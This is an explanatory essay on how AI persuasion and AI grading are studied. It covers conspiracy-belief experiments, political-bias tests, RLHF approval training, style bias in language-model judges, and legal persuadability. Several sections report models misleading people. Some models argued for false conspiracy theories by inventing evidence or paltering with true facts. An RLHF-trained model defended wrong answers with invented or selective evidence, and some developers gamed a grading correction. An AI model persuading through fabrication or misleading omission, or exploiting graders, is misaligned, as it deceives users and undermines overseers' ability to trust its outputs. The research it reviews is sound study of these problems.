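> Sunday opening works. Eastmere's library lent 14% more books in its first year of Sunday opening. In Norwold, 62% of Sunday visitors were families. Sunday opening brought in 8,000 new members across three counties.

The names and figures make each claim easy to check in principle. That suggests honesty, because a liar who gives an exact figure risks being caught. But it doesn't mean that anyone has checked the claims. If a conversation contained 37 claims and lasted 14 minutes, the typical length in the 2026 experiments, a participant would have about 23 seconds to check each one, even if she spent no time reading or replying. Collecting so many figures also used to take research, so a long list, like polished prose, was some evidence of care, but a model can now produce such a list almost instantly.

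A list can look like stronger support than it is, even if every item on it is true. The paragraph leaves out what Sunday opening would cost and whether people in this town want it. The three figures might also come from the same campaign leaflet, which would make them weaker evidence than three independent findings.

The damage a false claim does depends on how the argument uses it. Suppose 81% of claims are accurate, as they were overall in the 2025 experiments, and errors are independent. A chain of 37 claims, each depending on the one before, would have less than a 0.1% chance of being entirely accurate. If the 37 claims are separate pieces of evidence, about 30 of them could still support the conclusion.

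The participants in the 2026 experiments were bad at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with how much they felt the other side had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

This doesn't prove that they were merely counting. Someone who weighs the evidence carefully, which Petty and Cacioppo call taking the central route, will also be moved by a false figure if she has no reason to doubt it. An experimenter could test the cue directly by presenting the same evidence as either three long claims or nine short ones. If the nine persuaded people more, the number of claims would itself have an effect.

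### Facts for and against conspiracy theories

Some psychologists think that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories satisfy psychological needs, which would make evidence against them fairly useless. To test this, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers discuss their theories with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. (The study's data page, which added correction files in September 2026, now gives 2,044 believers in the main analyses.)

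Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* reports that participants first wrote down a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it. This let the model answer the reasons each person gave.

*Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, separates evidence from presentation better than the political experiments do. It tested eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. Belief still fell when participants knew that the model was trying to change their minds, when it answered concisely, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without giving any counterevidence, so fluent writing wasn't enough by itself. The result for concise answers also suggests that a few facts can work well if they answer a person's own reasons.

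The effect also doesn't seem to depend on people trusting a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when participants thought the model was a human. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Conspiracy beliefs were 0.38 standard deviations lower among people who discussed them with a model than among control groups who read a fact sheet or discussed something else with a model.

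A model can persuade without giving good reasons, because people in a conversation may accept a false claim as fact. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue either for it or against it. They checked the participants' theories and classified 91% as false. The first three experiments used GPT-4o, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100.

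| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as persuasive for a conspiracy theory as against it. Participants rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory, although across all four of the team's experiments combined, they rated the arguments against it as stronger. The largest changes in belief were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, belief moved by at least 40 points in the intended direction for 16% of people who heard the case against their theory, and for 7% of those who heard the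 case for it.

Telling the model to be accurate cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds but made little difference to its success in debunking them. The drop occurred partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. In the other 85%, it was still clearly less persuasive than it was without the instruction.

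It still raised belief, usually with accurate claims. Costello and colleagues compare this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a model arguing that the moon landing was staged can truthfully say that the flag appears to ripple and the sky has no stars, but leave out that a rod held up the flag and the camera's exposure was too short to capture stars.

A fact-checker who goes through such a case claim by claim may find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the inference or in the evidence the model left out. A reader has to know the subject to notice what is missing.

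In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to newer models that had permission to invent evidence. When asked to promote a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Of the three models that raised belief, Claude was the most persuasive but made false claims least often. In conversations meant to promote conspiracies, 41% of its claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Three models are too few to prove much, but the result fits the earlier sign that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones.

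### Fairness to the other side

Some claims in a persuasive text are about what opponents think, but none of these experiments reported how often the models attacked a straw man. The nearest measurements come from developers' tests for political bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mainly from American politics. Each pair asks for help from two opposing points of view, such as an essay for Democratic health policy and one for Republican health policy. Another model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. In 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

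A separate measure recorded how often an answer acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 46%, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 35%. Low scores aren't necessarily a fault, since many requests asked for a one-sided essay.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias. The worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, an older reasoning model, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. One of the three most common kinds of bias was "asymmetric coverage", which means emphasising one side when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer. Emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones, produced the most bias.

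Both tests can detect a model that argues well for one side and badly for the other, but an answer can pass without describing anyone's views accurately. Suppose a model writes two essays about the residents' association that wanted to pause road-building, one for the pause and one against it. The essays are even-handed, since each is 600 words long, contains five statistics and attacks a straw man. The first says that the council wants to concrete over every field in the district, and the second says that the residents want no more roads ever.

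Acknowledging opposing views doesn't solve this, because the acknowledgment can itself be a straw man, as in "although some residents hate all change." Even balance is partly a matter of interpretation. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, when grading, Claude gave more weight than GPT-5 to whether the two answers were comparable in substance and presentation.

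Anthropic says that it wants Claude to pass the ideological Turing test, which means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise. Its published scores don't measure this, because no supporters of the views judged the descriptions. To measure it, researchers could collect sentences in which a model describes an opposing view, compare them with what supporters of that view have published, and ask supporters whether they recognise their position. They should test newspaper columns the same way, to see whether the model misrepresents opposing views more often than human writers do.

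## Grading persuasive text without rewarding its style

Asking supporters of a view whether a model has described it fairly takes time, so developers usually rely on quicker graders. These are either people who choose between two answers or language models that score or compare texts. Developers also train models on graders' preferences, so a preference for long or confident answers can change how a model writes for everyone.

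### How a preference becomes a training target

On the website Chatbot Arena, a user sends one request to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The site uses these votes to rank the models with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula used to rank the debaters. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) that live votes cost too much for everyday development. AlpacaEval is a cheaper test with 805 fixed requests. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer to each request with a baseline model's answer, and the model's score is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

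Developers can't ask people about every answer a model produces in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect some human ratings and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. They adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that predicted approval, actual approval and correctness can differ. Training directly raises only predicted approval. It makes answers more correct only if people tend to approve of correct answers and the reward model has learned this.

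If people slightly prefer the longer of two answers with the same content, the reward model will probably score longer answers higher, and training will then make the answers longer. The same can happen with headings, bold type or a confident tone. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive, long or in agreement with the user. In another study they cite, a model's answers became longer and worse after it was trained on users' votes on answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

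In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) gave ten reward models concise, ordinary and detailed answers written by GPT-4. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. This alone doesn't show a bias, because a detailed answer may be more useful.

Hu and colleagues also tested three sizes of an open model, TÜLU 2, before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training made its answers 39% to 45% longer and raised its win rate on AlpacaEval. When they compared its answers with baseline answers of similar length, 68% to 84% of the gain remained, so length inflated the win rate but didn't account for most of the improvement.

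### More convincing but no more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training could make wrong answers more convincing. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to answer two-choice questions about a long passage and to argue for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. A second model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one.

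| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

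Training barely changed the share of correct answers. But when the reward was based on ratings of similar arguments, evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

After training, the model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and with subtle errors about causes. None of this requires purple prose, so a grader who only marked down ornate writing would have missed these faults. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), too long to read in three minutes, and both models were small. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can have this effect, but not of how often current models do the same.

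### What recent judges favour

Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave deliberately flawed answers to crowdworkers, experts and language models, and found that both human and model graders were too lenient towards factual errors. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 conference paper, found that model judges' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaved.

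Language-model judges have since improved in some respects. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five judges from 2026 and found that they hardly favoured an answer for its position in the pair. But all five still had a length-related bias, and changes of tone or references to authority could still affect their verdicts. Some changes of tone reversed nearly every judge's verdict, while others affected almost none. A panel of judges would therefore give less protection than one might expect, because its members would often make the same mistake.

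By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 of its judges, which it describes as too small to matter much in practice. *Judging the Judges* (2026) suggests one reason results might differ. Llama and two other judges preferred padded answers to the originals, Claude slightly preferred the originals, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. But every judge preferred complete answers to truncated ones in 88% to 100% of cases. So the apparent bias depends on the judge and on whether the extra words add content.

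A judge can ignore padding and still be bad at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *Reliability without Validity* also tested judges on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the answer key, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875, GPT-5.4 scored 0.606 and GPT-4o scored 0.309. I would want to test a judge on persuasive essays with known faults in their reasoning before trusting it to grade others.

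### Correcting a ranking for style

Style control is a statistical correction that estimates how much of a preference is due to features such as length and formatting. It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB + β(xA − xB))

Here θ is a model's quality, x is a feature of style such as length, and β is how strongly that feature affects votes. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability. Researchers can estimate β because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from request to request. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, they attribute the extra wins to length.

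Suppose A's quality exceeds B's by 0.2, A's answers exceed B's by 1 on the measure of style, and the style coefficient β is 0.4. A wins σ(0.6), or 65%, of comparisons. To correct for style, researchers set the style term to zero, which lowers A's win rate to σ(0.2), or 55%.

In 2024, LMSYS, the organisation that ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction for length, headings, bold type and lists. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) reports that length mattered by far the most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each of the others. The correction changed some models' rankings a lot.

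| Model | Place before correction | Place after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Dubois and colleagues applied the same idea to AlpacaEval and added a term for how hard each request was. Before the correction, one version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. They also had to stop developers from exploiting the correction by cutting short the answers that a model was getting wrong, so that the formula would attribute the losses to their length.

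The correction raised the scores' correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge favored long answers more than people did. But Dubois and colleagues note that the Arena's voters may have biases of their own, so agreement with them doesn't show that the better-reasoned answers scored higher.

### When the correction goes too far

Setting the style term to zero is right only if style adds nothing of value. Suppose A's answers are longer because they contain more good reasons, which account for 0.3 of the 0.4 that the formula attributes to length. A's real advantage is then 0.5, and it should win 62% of comparisons. A correction from 65% to 55% removes all of A's credit for those reasons. LMSYS acknowledges this problem with the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning.

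Hu and colleagues found what looks like over-correction on AlpacaEval. They gave GPT-4 three sets of instructions and had both human judges and a model compare its answers with the usual baseline.

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Win rate with people | Win rate with the judge | Judge's win rate after length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
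| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In all three cases the correction moved the judge further from people's preferences. If people were right to prefer the fuller answers, the correction went too far. But people may also favor length for its own sake, in which case some of the disagreement is desirable. The judge didn't simply favor more words, since answers that repeated the same text three times usually lost to the baseline.

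An alternative is to compare only answers of similar length. When Hu and colleagues did this, the judge's win rates came within about a point of human judges'. A writer who needs 600 words to give six good reasons then competes against another 600-word answer. Matching lengths avoids guessing how much credit length deserves, but it doesn't tell us whether a 200-word answer would have been better.

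Style control also can't correct for features that nobody has measured. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. LMArena, now called Arena, says a positive tone may also go with better answers, so it is still hard to separate style from quality.

False premises are a much more serious problem for this method. The formula doesn't measure truth, so θ covers everything that wins votes apart from the listed features. If a model persuades voters with invented statistics, style control counts those votes as evidence of quality.

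### Rewriting the same argument

Controlled rewriting avoids some of these difficulties by changing style on purpose. For example, a researcher could write a sound and an unsound version of an argument, both with true premises, then put each into plain and ornate prose and give each grader only one of the four texts.

| | Plain | Ornate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | In 2019, every house in Mill Lane flooded. The Khans' house is in Mill Lane. So it flooded. | In 2019, the ravenous river spared not one house in Mill Lane. There stands the Khans' house. So it, too, drank the flood. |
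| Unsound | In 2019, every house that flooded was in Mill Lane. The Khans' house is in Mill Lane. So it flooded. | In 2019, the ravenous river claimed not one house beyond Mill Lane. There stands the Khans' house. So it, too, drank the flood. |

In the unsound versions, some houses in Mill Lane may have stayed dry. All four versions have the same conclusion, so a grader's opinion about the Khans' house can't explain a difference in scores. Suppose graders give these average scores out of 10 over many such arguments.

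| Invented scores | Plain | Ornate | Gain from ornament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsound | 5.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

Soundness adds 2.0 points in plain prose and 1.4 in ornate prose, or 1.7 on average. Ornament adds 0.9 on average, but it helps the unsound arguments twice as much as the sound ones. Ornament may be hiding mistakes in the unsound arguments as well as pleasing graders. Or graders may rarely give more than 8, which would leave the sound arguments' scores less room to rise. The researcher could check this by adding some excellent arguments to see whether graders ever use the top of the scale.

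These comparisons are of little use if the rewriting changed the argument. People who haven't seen the other versions should reconstruct each one as a list of premises and a conclusion, and the researcher should then compare the lists. For example, they should list "spared not one house in Mill Lane" as "every house in Mill Lane flooded". The unsound versions need the same check, because a rewrite can accidentally repair a mistake. The researcher should discard pairs that fail and report how many. It also helps to include a plain paraphrase, in case graders react to any rewriting, whatever its style.

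### Plain ideas and grand ones

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 15 variants of each of 600 research ideas from computer science conference papers. Some variants changed only the style, for example by adding grand visions or overconfident claims. Others removed the supporting substance, added logical weaknesses or supplied more information. Six models judged the variants for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

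These are the results for the four general-purpose judges when they had no background literature to consult.

| Judge | Gave a higher score to the idea with more substance | Preferred a strong idea in plain prose to a weak one in persuasive prose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 1% |

Equal scores counted as failures, so Llama may often have given both ideas the same score instead of preferring the weaker one. A judge can also be insensitive to both style and quality. When Ji and colleagues gave background literature to OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, style barely changed its scores, but the model never scored the better idea higher.

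Style changed clarity scores most, which is reasonable because wording can make an idea clearer. It also changed feasibility scores, although a grand description doesn't make an experiment easier to carry out. If a funder had picked the top 30 ideas by score, changing the style would have replaced about five of them.

Asking the judges to consider the influence of style hardly helped. Giving them another model's notes on each text's style raised the rate at which they preferred strong ideas to well-packaged weak ones from 55% to 85%. But changes in style alone then moved their scores by an average of 1.00 points, up from 0.57. They had apparently started to mark down ornate writing, which is another form of over-correction. Notes from a small model that Ji and colleagues trained for this task raised the rate to 90% and reduced the effect of style from the original 0.57 points to 0.50.

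Two people checked whether the rewritten versions kept the original content. The paper's text says they did in 93.1% of 320 pairs, while a table gives 92.5% of 240. The rate was lowest, at 87.5%, for the most heavily promotional variants, so some of the apparent effect of hype may come from changes to the ideas. The "verbose" variants also added detail, which is hard to distinguish from substance. Most of the judges were small models, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

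Controlled rewriting can show that a grader is biased, but not whether a particular essay is sound. It also depends on the researcher's knowledge of the subject. If the researcher misses a false premise in an argument they consider sound, both the plain and the ornate versions will contain it, and graders who spot it will seem to be mistaken.

### Legal content and rhetorical form

A court should listen to the parties' arguments, but neither side should win simply for writing better. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how far language models meet this standard when judging hard legal cases.

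The experiment used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates, writing up to 300 words for each side. Then 20 versions of various models read the facts and two opposing arguments and decided which side should win. Each advocate argued both sides across the trials, so if the arguments made no difference, each would win about half the time.

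On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of trials, depending on the judge. To test whether its legal points or its writing made the difference, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the real case's arguments in half of the trials. If weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. The gap did narrow for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

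Two advocates then each argued against a copy of themselves, and only one copy had the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight tests. GPT-4o won 56% to 68% of trials with the summary, and GPT-5.1 won 51% to 59%. Content therefore seems to matter somewhat, and to help the weaker advocate more. But the eight tests aren't independent, because four judges considered arguments by the same two advocates.

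Persuasion also seemed strongest in American cases and weakest in Irish ones, as one would expect if the judges were responding to legal points and knew American law best. But the differences were significant for only 13 of the 40 combinations of judge and type of argument, and five cases from each country are too few to rule out that the differences came from the particular cases chosen.

Suttle and Lillis conclude that legal content plays some part, but that they can't say how much compared with rhetorical form. That seems right. The summary's small effect doesn't show that style accounts for the rest, because the advocates may have already worked out the same points from the facts. A better test would present the same points in several styles.

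Other results show that the models' decisions depended on more than law and facts. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% of trials for the most consistent judges and 58% for the least consistent. Position may have mattered more here than in the tests of 2026 judges because most of these models date from 2025 and because verdicts in close cases change more easily. Making more arguments helped with some judges and hurt with others.

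How an argument reached the judge could also affect the decision. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its initial decision in 11% of cases when it received the opposing argument in a fresh request, and in 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to that decision.

### Scoring the parts separately

A single score makes it hard to tell what a grader liked. In separate scoring, graders first reconstruct the argument, then give separate marks for its premises, its inferences and its treatment of opponents. This works best if a different grader marks each part, because a trained rater's scores for different qualities tend to rise and fall together, even when the rater has written definitions of those qualities.

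| Part | What the grader reads | What the grader decides |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | The list of premises and the evidence for each | Whether each premise is true or well supported |
| Inferences | The premises and conclusion in plain words | How well the premises would support the conclusion if they were true |
| Opponents | The essay's account of them and their own words | Whether the account is accurate and answers their best argument |

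The person marking the inferences doesn't see purple phrases such as "the ravenous river", and the person marking the treatment of opponents can catch a straw man that someone reading only the essay would miss. A developer training a model on these marks could reward it for fixing a particular fault rather than for sounding better overall.

Averaging the marks would undo much of the benefit of giving them separately. Suppose an argument by elimination gets 9 out of 10 each for its premises and its inferences as stated, but 1 for its treatment of opponents because it distorts the main alternative. The average is 6.3, although the author hasn't ruled out that alternative and so hasn't established the conclusion. If the straw man appears only in an aside, the same low mark may matter little. Graders also need to record which parts the conclusion depends on.

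Dividing a text into separate arguments is hard. Suttle and Lillis had two research assistants count the arguments in 50 legal submissions, and the assistants agreed on the number in only one submission. One of them divided the text more finely. If a sentence says that closing a street would clean the air and make room for market stalls, one grader may give it a single mark and another may give it two. The essay's mark would then depend on how the grader counted its reasons. Graders should agree on rules for dividing texts before they start, and the final mark shouldn't just be the sum of the marks for each argument.

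A shared list doesn't guarantee agreement about strength either. In the same study, two law graduates chose the more persuasive of two arguments for the same side, and they agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. They judged whole arguments, so separate marks might produce more agreement. But they probably disagreed partly because they had different views about which legal reasons matter, and a scoring sheet can't remove that difference.

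Separate scoring can't detect a false premise if the graders know only what the author tells them. A grader who had never heard of a pangolin would give "No mammal has scales" full marks, and a dozen such graders would agree. The method still puts the claim on its own line, so someone can look it up. If the evidence is private, as a shop's accounts often are, even a good grader can only mark the premise as unconfirmed.
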